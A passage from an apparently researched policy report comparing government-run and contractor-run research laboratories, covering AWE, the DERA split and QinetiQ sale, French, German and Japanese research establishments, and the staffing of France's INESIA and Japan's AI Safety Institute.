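AWE plc is now a *non-departmental public body*, a type of arm's-length body, and the ministry owns all of it. The ministry could have made it an executive agency staffed by civil servants, like the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but chose a looser form. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, AWE plc still employs the workforce, holds the nuclear site licences and works under a contract with the ministry, which owns the sites and their liabilities. The main change was who controls the company. UK Government Investments, which manages the state's shareholdings, helped recruit a new chair and board to replace oversight by the private shareholders, according to its *Atomic Weapons Establishment*.

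AWE still has to compete for staff after the change, which also brings the company closer to the government's controls on senior pay. Its workload is growing too. In 2025 the government committed £15 billion to the warhead programme over the current parliament. That money would probably have let AWE hire and build more under either owner, so growth since the transfer would be weak evidence that public ownership works better. The most important test of AWE's delivery is the new warhead, which is not due to enter service until at least the 2030s.

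### The National Nuclear Laboratory

The National Nuclear Laboratory spent much less time under a contractor. Serco, Battelle and the University of Manchester managed it from 2009 until 1 October 2013, when it became government-operated (National Nuclear Laboratory (2013)). The laboratory was not in financial trouble. In the last full year of the contract, it made an operating profit of almost £8 million on a record turnover of almost £87 million, according to its *Annual Report 2013* (2013).

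The change followed a government strategy for the nuclear industry that gave the laboratory a larger national role. The laboratory's managing director said the strategy brought the laboratory closer to the centre of government thinking on nuclear technical matters (National Nuclear Laboratory (2019)). Ministers may have found it easier to take advice from a laboratory they controlled. Poor commercial performance is unlikely to explain the change, because the laboratory's results were good.

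### Why Britain stopped and the United States did not

When an American laboratory gets into trouble, the government usually looks for another operator. Britain instead ended contractor operation, even at two laboratories that were doing well.

| Laboratory | Operator | Length of contract | Time under contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPL | A company | Five years at first, ten from 2004 | 19 years |
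| AWE | Two consortia, mainly of companies | Until 2025 for the second | 28 years |
| National Nuclear Laboratory | A company, a non-profit and a university | Ended after about four and a half years | About four and a half years |
| US national laboratories | Universities, non-profits and companies | Usually five years at a time, often extended | Often since their founding |

Contract length does not explain the difference. AWE's operator had a much longer contract than most American operators have, and still lost it. Willetts was right that a university would hesitate to invest in a laboratory it might soon lose, but American operators also have time-limited contracts, and UT-Battelle has rebuilt much of Oak Ridge under one that the government keeps extending. At NPL, the lack of any expectation of renewal probably mattered more than the contract's length.

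Profit is not a good general explanation either. It may have mattered at AWE, where the ministry wanted to remove the commercial arrangements. But the National Nuclear Laboratory had a university and a non-profit among its managers, and its contract ended soonest. At Los Alamos, safety problems persisted whether or not the operator sought a profit.

The state's own expertise is harder to assess, because there are no comparable figures for how many officials could judge the work at each British laboratory. The NPL buildings show that such officials can limit the damage when a contract fails, but not that a shortage of expertise caused Britain to give up contractor operation. The much larger American system has also had expensive failures of supervision.

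The evidence fits better with the explanation that Britain had a ready alternative to contractor operation that the United States lacks. At NPL and AWE, the staff already worked for a separate company, so the state could take over the company without changing their employer or making them civil servants. The National Nuclear Laboratory was also a company that the state could run without a managing contractor. If the US Department of Energy took over a laboratory directly, it would normally have to move thousands of people onto civil-service terms.

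This made it easier for Britain to end contractor operation, but ministers had other reasons for doing so. They wanted university partners at NPL, closer control at AWE and a stronger national role for the nuclear laboratory. A government with different priorities might have renewed all three contracts.

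## The division of Britain's defence research agency and the sale of QinetiQ

The Ministry of Defence hired a contractor to run AWE, but in 2001 it split the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which held its other laboratories, in two. About a quarter of the staff stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The rest joined a new company, QinetiQ, which the ministry sold in stages from 2003.

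### DERA before the split

The ministry created DERA in April 1995 by merging the Defence Research Agency with about a dozen other scientific and technical offices. DERA did research, advised the ministry on what equipment to buy, and ran the ranges where the armed forces tested it. It had a turnover of more than £1 billion a year and a staff of 11,500, including 9,000 research scientists, according to Physics World. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), the fullest account of the sale, gives a figure of just over 12,000 staff at the time of the split.

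DERA was a *trading fund*, a government body that pays its way by charging customers. Nearly all its income came from the ministry, but it was also expected to act commercially, which caused some tension. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1994), a member warned that DERA's predecessor should not let the pursuit of income distract it from giving the ministry technical advice.

Between 1992 and 1998 the ministry's research budget fell by more than 40% in real terms, to less than £500 million. DERA could no longer afford the same range of expertise, and its managers began looking for money elsewhere.

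### The options, and who proposed them

In October 1997 DERA's managers published five options. DERA could carry on as it was, hand its work to university-run laboratories, expand into civil markets, become a company with outside shareholders, or give up any work that the defence industry could do. The managers recommended either the university-run laboratories or the company, and pointed out that only the company would bring the Treasury much more money than the existing arrangement. They estimated that selling all of DERA would raise £780 million.

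The government chose a part-sale in its defence review of July 1998. The Public Accounts Committee examines public spending for the House of Commons. According to its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*, published in June 2008, the ministry accepted the managers' recommendation without independent checks, although private investment could make the managers rich and they had not pointed this out. The ministry saw no reason to have validated what it regarded as a policy decision. But it had relied on the agency's own managers to analyse the agency's future, and their interests could differ from the state's.

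The ministry's advisers then worked up four ways of doing it:

| Model | What the ministry would sell | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Nearly all of DERA, with limits on its work for others | Very little |
| Core Competence | About three-quarters of DERA | The most sensitive work |
| Go Co plus | Selected parts | Most of DERA |
| Trust | A company that would share ownership of most staff and facilities | A public body that would own the other share and lead on some of the work |

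### Objections from Washington and Parliament

The ministry and DERA's managers first preferred Reliance. The US Department of Defense objected, because DERA's scientists worked with American government laboratories and had access to their secrets. Hansard (2000) lists several senior American officials who wrote to the ministry, including Jacques Gansler, the under secretary responsible for buying weapons. The ministry dropped Reliance in May 1999.

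Michael Spicer, a Conservative MP with a DERA site in his constituency, explained the American worry in a debate reported in Hansard (2000). If an American laboratory scientist told a British government colleague about a new sensor, the information might reach a company that competed with American firms, so the scientist might say less. Spicer thought Britain gained more from these exchanges than it gave. He quoted a scientist at a US naval laboratory who expected "a big loss in exchange of information".

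Lewis Moonie, the minister who replied to Spicer, said the government had also considered making DERA a company with the state as majority owner. It rejected this because the staff would no longer be civil servants and the company would owe duties to outside shareholders. Foreign partners also wanted to know whether the person they were talking to worked for the government or for a business. They cannot have objected to private employment itself, since a private consortium already ran AWE, which handles some of the most closely held secrets the two countries share. The difference was probably that AWE had one main customer, whereas the new company would be looking for others.

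The ministry settled on Core Competence, and Moonie said it met the American concerns. But the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the risks far outweighed the benefits. According to Public Finance's *MPs slam revised plans for defence research sell-off* (2000), the committee said nobody had tested the assumption that private ownership would be cheaper. It also criticised the division of the proceeds. The ministry would keep the first £250 million and the Treasury would take the rest, so the department that depended on DERA's science might have to sell at a time that suited the Treasury. The National Audit Office later said this arrangement gave the ministry less reason to seek more than £250 million.

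In July 2000 the government decided to go ahead with dividing the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) and selling part of it. Baroness Symons, the minister for defence procurement, argued that DERA could no longer get enough work from the Ministry of Defence to survive as a public body.

### How the ministry divided the work

The ministry went through DERA division by division and kept the most sensitive work. Symons said in a statement in Hansard (2000) that the state would continue to oversee defence science at a high level, get impartial advice from its own staff, and manage research with other countries. It would also keep chemical and biological defence at Porton Down, most of the Centre for Defence Analysis, and the Defence Radiological Protection Service.

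| | Dstl | QinetiQ |
|---|---|---|
| Staff planned in 2000 | Just under 3,000 | About 9,000 |
| Main work | Sensitive research, impartial advice, foreign collaboration | Most other research, procurement advice, test ranges |
| Form in July 2001 | Trading fund within the ministry | Company wholly owned by the ministry |
| Staff in recent figures | 5,063 | 8,000 |

The state kept the work that was too sensitive to share with a business, but some of the work it transferred to QinetiQ was also important. The ministry could not buy weapons safely without the test ranges, for example, but it gave them to QinetiQ without a competition. Symons expected the new company to remain the ministry's largest source of independent scientific and technical capability, so the state would have to buy much of the other expertise it needed.

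Dividing DERA's knowledge was harder than dividing its staff. Defence companies had given DERA technical information freely because they saw it as part of the ministry, and often nobody had kept good records. The ministry and DERA spent about eight months checking about 148,000 records. QinetiQ could take DERA's own inventions if the division that made them was moving to QinetiQ, but it could keep a defence company's information only to support continuing work for the ministry. Most records from international projects went to Dstl. Some companies complained that the descriptions were too vague to show whether QinetiQ, a future competitor, had retained their secrets, though nobody had sued by 2007.

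The two organisations also got separate computer systems and filing, and separate premises on shared sites. These measures could stop documents from passing between them, but people took what they knew with them. The organisations ran as separate bodies for three months before the legal split on 1 July 2001.

### Protecting the advice

QinetiQ would advise the ministry on equipment while also hoping to help manufacturers sell it. The ministry tried to control this conflict through a *special share*, which gave it powers that ordinary shareholders did not have. It could veto contracts that would give others unacceptable influence over the company, protect assets that mattered to defence, and require QinetiQ to follow conflict-of-interest rules called the Compliance Regime.

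If QinetiQ was advising the ministry on which radar to buy and a radar manufacturer asked it to join a bid, QinetiQ had to report the conflict and propose a "firewall", usually separate teams with separate computers and files. If the firewall was not enough and the ministry had no other independent adviser, the ministry could make QinetiQ withdraw from the bid.

QinetiQ reported more than 310 possible conflicts in the first five years. In 43% of cases the ministry required a firewall, and in 36% it found no conflict. QinetiQ dropped the other 21%. The auditors thought the rules seemed to be working, but nobody outside the arrangement was checking whether the firewalls held. Possible conflicts arose this often even while QinetiQ was barred from defence manufacturing. That bar ended in April 2008, and the Public Accounts Committee warned that conflicts would increase if QinetiQ won more supply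 contracts.

### Carlyle's purchase

QinetiQ's board wanted to float the company on the stock market at once. The ministry refused in January 2002, because the market was poor and QinetiQ had traded for less than a year. The ministry decided instead to sell a minority stake to an investor who would help prepare the company for flotation. It excluded defence manufacturers, so the remaining candidates were mainly private equity firms, which buy into businesses and aim to sell at a profit within a few years.

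Sixteen bidders returned the first questionnaire, and seven made early offers that valued QinetiQ at £450 million to £600 million. The ministry shortlisted four, and only two made final bids that met its terms. In September 2002 it chose the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, which valued the business at £374 million.

When Carlyle became the sole negotiating partner, QinetiQ's pension fund had a deficit and the company was still negotiating its contract for the test ranges. Carlyle obtained reductions of £25 million for the pensions and £30 million for the ranges, which lowered the valuation to £319 million. The ministry also sold Carlyle a further 2.5% of the shares for £3 million. Those shares were worth £27 million at the flotation.

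The sale closed on 28 February 2003. Carlyle paid £42.2 million for 33.8% of the shares, and employees bought 3.7%. The ministry received £155 million, mostly from loan repayments and the later sale of a surplus property.

Carlyle could buy a third of the shares so cheaply because debt financed much of the business. The business was valued at £319 million, but about £194 million of that was debt, which left the shares worth £125 million. If the business rose in value by 10% and its debt did not change, the shareholders would gain the full £32 million, and their shares would rise by about 26%. A 10% fall would reduce the value of their shares by the same proportion.

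### The contract for the test ranges

On the day the sale closed, the ministry and QinetiQ signed the Long Term Partnering Agreement, a 25-year contract worth up to £5.6 billion for QinetiQ to run the ranges. Before this, each customer had paid part of the ranges' fixed costs, which made trials so expensive that the armed forces avoided using the ranges. Under the contract, the ministry pays the fixed costs centrally and each customer pays only the direct cost of its trial. The ministry and QinetiQ renegotiate prices every five years.

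The ministry was negotiating a contract with QinetiQ as a customer while also selling the company. A cheaper contract would save the ministry money for 25 years but lower the price of the shares. The ministry gave the two jobs to separate teams to avoid a conflict, but neither team had properly worked out what the contract was worth to QinetiQ. The auditors concluded that the ministry could not know whether it had got a better contract in return for the £30 million it gave up in the valuation. The ministry and its bankers, UBS Warburg, disagreed and thought a different approach would not have raised more.

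The contract also made QinetiQ hard to replace. The auditors told the ministry to act as an "intelligent customer" and work out what the services should cost. They found no comparable supplier in Britain, so they suggested using QinetiQ's own past costs and prices abroad for comparison. From the tenth year, QinetiQ could end the contract if it rejected a price review, which strengthened its position. In 2025 the ministry extended the agreement to 2033.

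### The flotation and the managers' gains

QinetiQ bought eight companies between 2002 and 2005, half of them American, and its operating profit rose by 261% between 2003 and 2006. Most of the revenue growth came from the American purchases. In February 2006 the flotation valued its shares at £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money.

Carlyle had designed a share scheme to reward managers for such growth, with advice from the managers themselves. If the value of the shares more than tripled, 255 senior managers would receive a larger percentage of the company. If it more than quadrupled, the top ten would receive more again. They would lose their investment if the value did not rise by at least 20%. The National Audit Office gives the results at flotation:

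| Investor | Invested | Value at flotation | Value per £1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten managers | £0.54 million | £107.45 million | £200 |
| Next 245 managers | £0.45 million | £65.26 million | £145 |
| Staff share-purchase scheme | £4.63 million | £41.04 million | £9 |
| Carlyle | £42.25 million | £374.22 million | £9 |
| Ministry of Defence | £78.12 million | £689.92 million | £9 |

John Chisholm, who had run DERA and then QinetiQ, held shares worth almost £26 million. When the ministry approved the scheme, it had modelled growth of up to five times and expected him to make at most £10 million. The company's non-executive directors commissioned a model with higher growth only after that approval.

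### The auditors, the committee and the ministry

By the end of October 2007 the ministry had received £576 million after deducting £76 million in costs, and it still held 19% of QinetiQ, worth £235 million. The National Audit Office called the value for money "mixed". It credited the ministry with running the flotation well and with keeping most of the shares in 2003. The ministry therefore earned a return of 99% a year on its stake while Carlyle was an investor, not far below Carlyle's 112%.

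Critics focused mainly on the 2003 sale. A consultancy working for the auditors thought the business had been worth £341 million to £513 million then, compared with Carlyle's £319 million. The auditors argued that a longer shortlist and a finished contract would probably have produced more competition, and that managers would have delivered the same growth for less money. The ministry replied that only a real offer could show what QinetiQ was worth. That objection is fair because the valuation was made years later, but a single acceptable bidder is also weak evidence of a market price.

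The Public Accounts Committee was harsher. Its chairman, Edward Leigh, said the sale had protected an important business but that the taxpayer was the "fall guy" (Public Finance, 2008). The committee had questioned Chisholm in December 2007 (*Select Committee on Public Accounts Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). He pointed out that managers could have lost their whole investment, and the chairman answered that a secure contract from the ministry made this very unlikely. Chisholm agreed that he had wanted the share set aside for staff and managers to rise from 10% to 20%, but said this was to bring more employees into the scheme.

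The committee said the taxpayer could have received about £90 million more if managers and staff had invested half as much and the state had started with a slightly larger stake. The top ten managers would still have had shares worth £49.2 million. Both figures depend on QinetiQ growing just as fast under those terms, which nobody can test.

The Ministry of Defence (2008) called the £90 million "pure speculation" that ignored the realities of negotiation. It said the sale had raised £800 million and given 13,000 staff a sustainable future. Shifrin (2008) reported in *Government responds to Qinetiq furore* that the government was still defending the deal that October. The deal also had supporters outside government, including Butler (2008), who wrote in *Not a scandal but a textbook success* that the MPs were financially naive.

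Both sides argued mostly about money. For a state that needs scientists, the more worrying finding is that the ministry lacked the knowledge to negotiate well. It had technical experts and paid £28 million for consultants, but it took no specialist advice on the share scheme. The people who best understood QinetiQ's prospects also stood to gain from the sale.

### What became of the state's expertise

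Some people think the split did lasting damage, but the evidence is limited. In 2015 the chair of a House of Commons committee said that DERA's destruction had taken much of Britain's research capability with it and weakened the relationship with the United States. However, the research budget had fallen sharply before the split, so some of the expertise would probably have gone anyway. The auditors could not tell whether QinetiQ's research was better or worse than DERA's, because the ministry had not finished developing measures of research output and had no DERA baseline for comparison.

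Dstl kept a good reputation, and in 2007 the Defence Committee reported that it was regarded as a world authority in many fields. MPs worried about its funding and asked for more research money, although the ministry's chief scientific adviser thought it was not needed "at the moment" (The Register, 2007). Two years later the committee called new cuts short-sighted, according to *MPs slam defence research cuts* (Williams, 2009). Dstl's reputation is only indirect evidence of whether its scientists can catch a supplier's mistake. A better test would compare their advice on particular purchases with how the equipment later performed.

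The state also remained dependent on the company it had sold. In 2006 the ministry still provided 57% of QinetiQ's revenue, or about £600 million, and awarded most of this work without competition. It planned to reduce QinetiQ's guaranteed share of the research budget each year and open the rest to other bidders. But in 2007 it was not tracking how much of that budget QinetiQ received in total, so it could not easily tell whether the policy was working.

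The ministry originally pursued the sale partly because it wanted more flexibility over pay to recruit people with scarce skills. QinetiQ gained that flexibility and linked pay to the market and to performance. Its resignation rate stayed below an industry benchmark, though the auditors lacked the information to say whether it had solved its skills shortages. They did not compare it with Dstl. Dstl's staff, who had to judge QinetiQ's work, remained civil servants under the pay rules that had made recruitment difficult.

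Dstl has since grown well beyond its original 3,000 staff, partly by taking over other government scientists, such as the Home Office's Centre for Applied Science and Technology in 2018. Dstl was legally a continuation of DERA's trading fund, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2012/13* (2013), and it remained a trading fund until April 2017. It is now an executive agency financed through the ministry's budget. This removes some of the pressure to sell its time that had worried the House of Lords in 1994, but leaves Dstl more directly exposed to cuts in the ministry's spending.

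The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 led to another reorganisation. It recommended a Defence Research and Evaluation organisation for early-stage research, and a separate body, UK Defence Innovation, to bring commercial technology to the armed forces faster. Dstl works on AI, where much of the technology comes from companies. In 2022 it set up a defence research centre with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to study topics such as the limits of AI systems and how to train them with little data.

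### Where to draw the line

The ministry was right to keep work that depended on other governments' secrets. Chemical and biological defence also had few other customers, and the government needed it at short notice after the Salisbury poisoning. Much of the research that moved to QinetiQ was easier to sell. When several companies and universities can do similar work, the ministry can compare their results and switch suppliers.

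The test ranges and the procurement advice fit this division less well. Neither was secret enough to stay in government under the rule of 2000, but the ministry could not easily replace the ranges, and it needed the advice to judge other suppliers. Under its present criteria for staying an intelligent customer, the ministry would probably keep more of the advice in government. A contractor could still have done the daily work at the ranges, as Serco did in part before 2001. To run a competition for that work, the ministry would have needed enough staff who understood the ranges' costs, and it should have settled the contract before selling the company that held it.

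## Public research establishments in France, Germany and Japan

France, Germany and Japan keep many of their scientists outside the ministries without hiring a contractor to employ them. A law, decree or founding charter makes the laboratory a separate organisation, and the government funds it directly. The founding document covers much of what an American operating contract would, such as the laboratory's mission and who runs it.

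Most of these organisations have *legal personality*, which means that they can own buildings, sign contracts and employ people in their own name. It does not determine whether their researchers are civil servants, and the answer differs even within France:

| Body | Legal form | Who chooses the head | Main public money | Status of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNRS (all sciences) and Inria (computing), France | Scientific and technological establishment | The government, by decree | Annual grant | Permanent staff are civil servants |
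| CEA (nuclear energy and weapons), France | Industrial and commercial establishment | The government, by decree | Annual grants from civil and defence budgets | Employees under private law |
| PTB (measurement), Germany | Federal agency without legal personality | The economics ministry | The ministry's budget | Civil servants and other federal employees |
| Max Planck (basic research) and Fraunhofer (applied research), Germany | Associations under private law | The association's own senate | Federal and state grants | The association's employees, mostly on public-sector pay |
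| Helmholtz centres (large research facilities), Germany | Separate bodies in several legal forms | Usually the centre's supervisory board | Federal and state grants | The centre's employees, mostly on public-sector pay |
| RIKEN (general science), AIST (industrial technology) and NIMS (materials), Japan | National research and development agency | The responsible minister | Operating grant | Not civil servants |

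### Civil servants and private employees in France

CNRS, the largest French research body, has about 11,000 permanent researchers. They are civil servants, as are the permanent researchers at Inria. Candidates enter a yearly national competition in which a panel of mostly scientists ranks them on their record and research plans. In recent years CNRS has offered about 250 of these posts a year. Foreigners can apply, which is unusual in the French civil service. Recruits who pass a one-year probation can normally stay until they retire.

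This protects scientists well when a project ends or ministers lose interest in a subject. They can also take leave to work for a company and return later. But CNRS has little room to match an outside offer, because national tables set most of its researchers' pay. The competition is also slow, since someone who applies in January typically starts in October. CNRS and Inria can hire people faster on contract, but most of those jobs are temporary.

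The CEA, founded in 1945, does research on nuclear energy and designs France's nuclear warheads. Its legal form was meant for public bodies that operate more like businesses. Apart from the head and the chief accountant, the staff of such a body work under private employment law. The CEA can therefore recruit an engineer without a national competition and negotiate pay under its own collective agreement. Like the United States and Britain, France has a weapons laboratory whose staff are not civil servants, but it has never needed a separate operator to employ them.

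The French state still limits how much the CEA can spend on salaries in total. A committee of officials from several ministries reviews how fast the wage bill grows at public establishments of this type, much as the US Department of Energy approves its operators' plans for raises. The CEA can give one engineer a large raise, but it cannot freely decide to spend 10% more on salaries.

Neither form protects an establishment's budget. Establishments agree goals with their ministries several years at a time, but parliament votes on the money each year and the government can cancel some of it during the year. In February 2024 it cancelled about €900 million for research and higher education. An establishment with thousands of permanent civil servants cannot easily save money on their salaries, so it is likely to cut equipment, recruitment and temporary jobs first.

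### INESIA, an institute without employees of its own

France chose a much looser arrangement for AI. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025 and, according to LNE (2025), brings together four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria
- PEReN, a government office that uses data science to examine digital platforms
- LNE itself, the national measurement and testing laboratory

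The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The government did not create a new legal entity for it.

INESIA cannot employ anyone or hold its own budget. Its people work under three sets of employment rules. ANSSI and PEReN are part of the central state, Inria's permanent researchers were hired through competitive selection, and LNE is an industrial and commercial establishment like the CEA. If INESIA needs another specialist in testing language models, one of these four bodies has to provide the post and the salary. LNE could probably make a permanent hire fastest.

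INESIA's size is hard to determine because it depends on how much time the four bodies give it. The nearest budget figure is for the SGDSN, the secretariat that steers it. The French Senate reports that the 2026 budget added 18 full-time posts to the SGDSN and removed 25 from other services under the prime minister. The SGDSN is also responsible for ANSSI and other security work, so INESIA may have received only a few of the 18.

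France had the advantage of starting with people who already knew how to test AI systems. LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems over more than 15 years. Much of that work predates today's general-purpose models, so it is better evidence of skill in designing fair tests than of expertise in frontier AI. The Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l’IA* (2025), a government policy document, called INESIA the first of its kind in Europe. That can be true only of the European Union, because Britain had set up its own institute in 2023.

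### German agencies and research societies

The German government employs some of its scientists directly. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) maintains the country's measurement standards, as NPL does in Britain and NIST does in the United States. It is part of the federal administration and answers to the economics ministry. The ministry can easily ask it for a particular test or piece of advice, but PTB has to recruit within federal pay and staffing rules.

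The Max Planck, Fraunhofer and Helmholtz organisations are further from the ministries. With the Leibniz Association, a fourth group of institutes, they had the equivalent of 100,417 full-time staff in 2024, of whom 55,353 were scientists. These figures come from Keller (2026), *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Dr. Andreas Keller*, a submission to a parliamentary committee on behalf of the education and science union GEW.

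Germany's federal and state governments split the Max Planck Society's basic grant equally. For Fraunhofer and Helmholtz, the federal government pays 90% of the public grants and the states pay the rest. Fraunhofer has to earn most of its remaining income from research contracts and competitive projects, so it depends more than the other two on what customers want.

The government has less direct control over these bodies than over PTB. It has representatives on their governing boards, and the responsible federal ministry must approve the yearly budget of each body that receives a regular federal grant. But the Max Planck Society chooses its own directors and lets them choose their research. A ministry that urgently needed an AI model examined could ask a Max Planck institute to do it, but could not assign the work.

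Their funding is unusually predictable. The four organisations received €8.7 billion in basic grants in 2024, and the governments have agreed to increase this by 3% a year until at least 2030, or about 1% a year in real terms if inflation is 2%. If they keep that promise, the grants will reach about €10.4 billion in 2030. No American laboratory operator has a comparable promise, as the layoffs at the renewable energy laboratory showed.

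### Germany's limit on pay

These organisations employ their staff outside the civil service, but their freedom over pay is still limited. In its annual budget law, parliament attaches a condition to research grants called the *Besserstellungsverbot*, or ban on better treatment. A body with a regular federal grant may not give its staff better terms than comparable federal employees receive.

The ban also covers bodies that receive only project grants, if public grants pay for more than half of their total spending. One more grant could therefore raise the publicly funded share of a small institute's spending from 49% to 51% and put its director's salary in breach of the ban. In August 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, proposed a change. Its *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Flexibilisierung* argued that the rule threatened such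 institutes' participation in federal research programmes, because some paid their managers above the public scale.

The law on scientific freedom (*Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz*) had already created an exception in 2012 for 11 listed institutions and groups, including all four large research organisations. They could pay scientists more than the federal rate if the extra money came neither directly nor indirectly from German public funds. According to Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a regional health-industry portal, the law also let them use their budgets more flexibly.

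If a Fraunhofer institute wanted to pay the head of a machine-learning group €130,000, and a comparable federal employee would earn €100,000, it could take the other €30,000 from a contract with a car manufacturer but not from its basic grant. The exception also excludes people with general administrative or infrastructure duties, so an engineer who keeps the whole institute's computers running would probably not qualify, although AI research depends on such people.

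The organisations have rarely used this exception. Keller cites an official monitoring report showing that only Fraunhofer had used it, to pay supplements to 180 managers, and concludes that there was little need to extend it. But low use does not show low need, because an institute without much private income cannot use the exception however badly it needs to raise a salary. Fraunhofer does far more work for companies than the Max Planck Society does, which could explain why only Fraunhofer used it.

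Keller would prefer the research organisations to sign collective agreements. Since 2025 the budget law has allowed better terms if a collective agreement provides for them, but most of the organisations are not bound by one and apply public-sector pay scales by choice. Negotiation could help both directors and junior staff. It would also give GEW more influence, and the other unions or the ministries might not accept high salaries for a few specialists.

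Parliament extended the exception in 2026. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026), covered non-profit research institutes without a regular federal grant, which would no longer have to apply for permission case by case. The Bundestag's research committee expanded the list of named institutions from 11 to 15 and allowed them to use European Union grants for higher pay where EU rules permit it, according to Haufe's *Forschungsausschuss billigt Reform des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026).

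The Bundestag passed the reform on 24 September and the Bundesrat approved it on 16 October. Baden-Württemberg's research minister expected 150 institutions to benefit, according to dpa-AFX's *Forschungseinrichtungen dürfen Top-Forscher besser bezahlen* (2026). But nothing changes for posts paid from ordinary public budgets. If the German government founded an AI laboratory and paid all its costs, the laboratory could not use the exception because it would have no outside money.

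The law does not cover PTB or other federal agencies with research duties. According to the Bundesregierung, the cabinet decided in May 2012 to seek similar flexibility for them.

### Why so many German researchers have temporary contracts

The stable grants have not led to permanent jobs for most scientists. Keller calculates that 58.7% of the four organisations' scientists in the three main pay groups had fixed-term contracts in 2024, even without counting doctoral researchers. In the lowest of these groups, where most scientists start, the share was 80.8% across the four organisations and 95.8% at the Max Planck Society.

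Many of the contracts are also short. In 2020, 47% of fixed-term contracts for scientists at research institutes outside the universities lasted no more than a year, and 16% lasted less than six months.

In 1976 only 15.7% of the Max Planck Society's scientists had temporary contracts. Keller cites the historian Ariane Leendertz, who found that managers at first wanted more of them to stop the workforce from ageing and posts from becoming blocked. By about 2000 they also wanted to be able to close old departments and offer new directors as many vacant posts as possible. Temporary contracts suit a society that hires famous scientists and builds institutes around them, but they would be a poor way to maintain skills that take ten years to learn, such as those of a weapons designer.

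Parliament has started to limit the practice. Deutschlandfunk's *Beschluss über Mindestlaufzeit für Verträge von Wissenschaftlern* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bundestag set a minimum length for first contracts of three years before a doctorate and two years after it. These minimums will prevent the shortest contracts but will not make anyone permanent. The research ministry had found a need for such rules. According to BMFTR's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich* (2026), a 2022 evaluation found some improvement since 2015, but not enough for the ministry to regard it as lasting.

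### Japan's research agencies

From 2001, Japan moved many state laboratories out of its ministries and made them *incorporated administrative agencies*, with their own legal personality. Those that mainly do research have been classed separately since 2015 as *national research and development agencies*. A minister appoints the president, sets goals for five to seven years and assesses whether the agency has met them. The agency receives an operating grant that it can divide between salaries, equipment and projects more freely than a ministry could.

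Staff at the Japanese agencies are not civil servants, though those at AIST, which does research for industry, were until 2005. The agencies write their own pay rules, but by law they must take civil-service pay into account, and they have to publish how their salaries compare.

A 2016 law gave RIKEN, AIST and NIMS a special status because the government wanted them to compete with the best laboratories abroad. The three institutes may consider the need to attract internationally outstanding people when they set pay. In return, the government supervises them more closely. The cabinet's science council advises on their goals, and the minister can dismiss an institute's president if its research results deteriorate badly. The status makes high salaries for a few scientists easier to justify, but it does not fund them. Parliament still approves the operating grant each year, although the goals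 cover a much longer period.

### The dispute at RIKEN

RIKEN has long employed most of its researchers on fixed-term contracts. In 2013 Japan gave temporary workers the right to a permanent contract after more than five years with the same employer. Parliament then extended the period to ten years for researchers, because many research projects last longer than five.

In 2016 RIKEN adopted a ten-year limit on the employment of such researchers, counted from April 2013. The first group would therefore have to leave at the end of March 2023, just before they could claim permanent jobs. RIKEN's union counted 203 people who would reach the limit. Some of them led laboratories that would close, and the union estimated that another 177 people would lose their jobs because of the closures.

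A laboratory leader sued RIKEN in 2022, and the dispute drew attention from scientists abroad. RIKEN argued that research needs people to move between institutions. It later dropped the general limit and found new posts for some of those affected, but by the union's count roughly half of the 203 still lost their jobs.

RIKEN's case for mobility is reasonable for postdocs, who often benefit from working in several places. It is weaker for someone who has run a laboratory for ten years, because their departure can also end their team's work. RIKEN had planned to raise the permanent share of its research staff from around 10% to 40%, which suggests that its managers also saw a problem.

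RIKEN's legal form did not force it to do this. AIST has the same form and special status, but most of its researchers have permanent jobs. The difference comes mainly from how each agency chooses to recruit and how much of its work depends on temporary projects.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an incorporated administrative agency under the economy ministry. The institute is not a separate legal entity. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in it, and IPA houses its secretariat.

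The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper on strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, puts the institute's staff at 31, including people who also hold jobs at IPA or RIKEN. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The institute received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal year 2024.

The Cabinet Office's assessment found that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or test models. Japan's national laboratories had relevant expertise, but the institute could not direct them and only used what they produced. For example, the institute supplied other countries, under its own name, with a dataset that the National Institute of Informatics had created to make Japanese language models safer. NEC, an electronics company, built a tool that automatically checks models for harmful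 output, also for release under the institute's name. The institute mostly wrote safety guides for companies, and did not examine models for backdoors or deliberate attempts to influence users' opinions.

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for about 200 staff, on the British model. The Cabinet Office plans to have 60 staff in the first year and 100 by fiscal year 2028. The supplementary budget for fiscal year 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion for the expansion, about 23 times the earlier amount, though part of the money pays AIST for research on robot safety.

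Ministries are to lend some of the people. In February 2026 the government began asking them for 13 officials, who would fill almost half of the gap between 31 and 60. The plan assigns them as follows:

| Work | Officials |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and finance | 5 |
| Management, finance, personnel and relations with companies | 3 |
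| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

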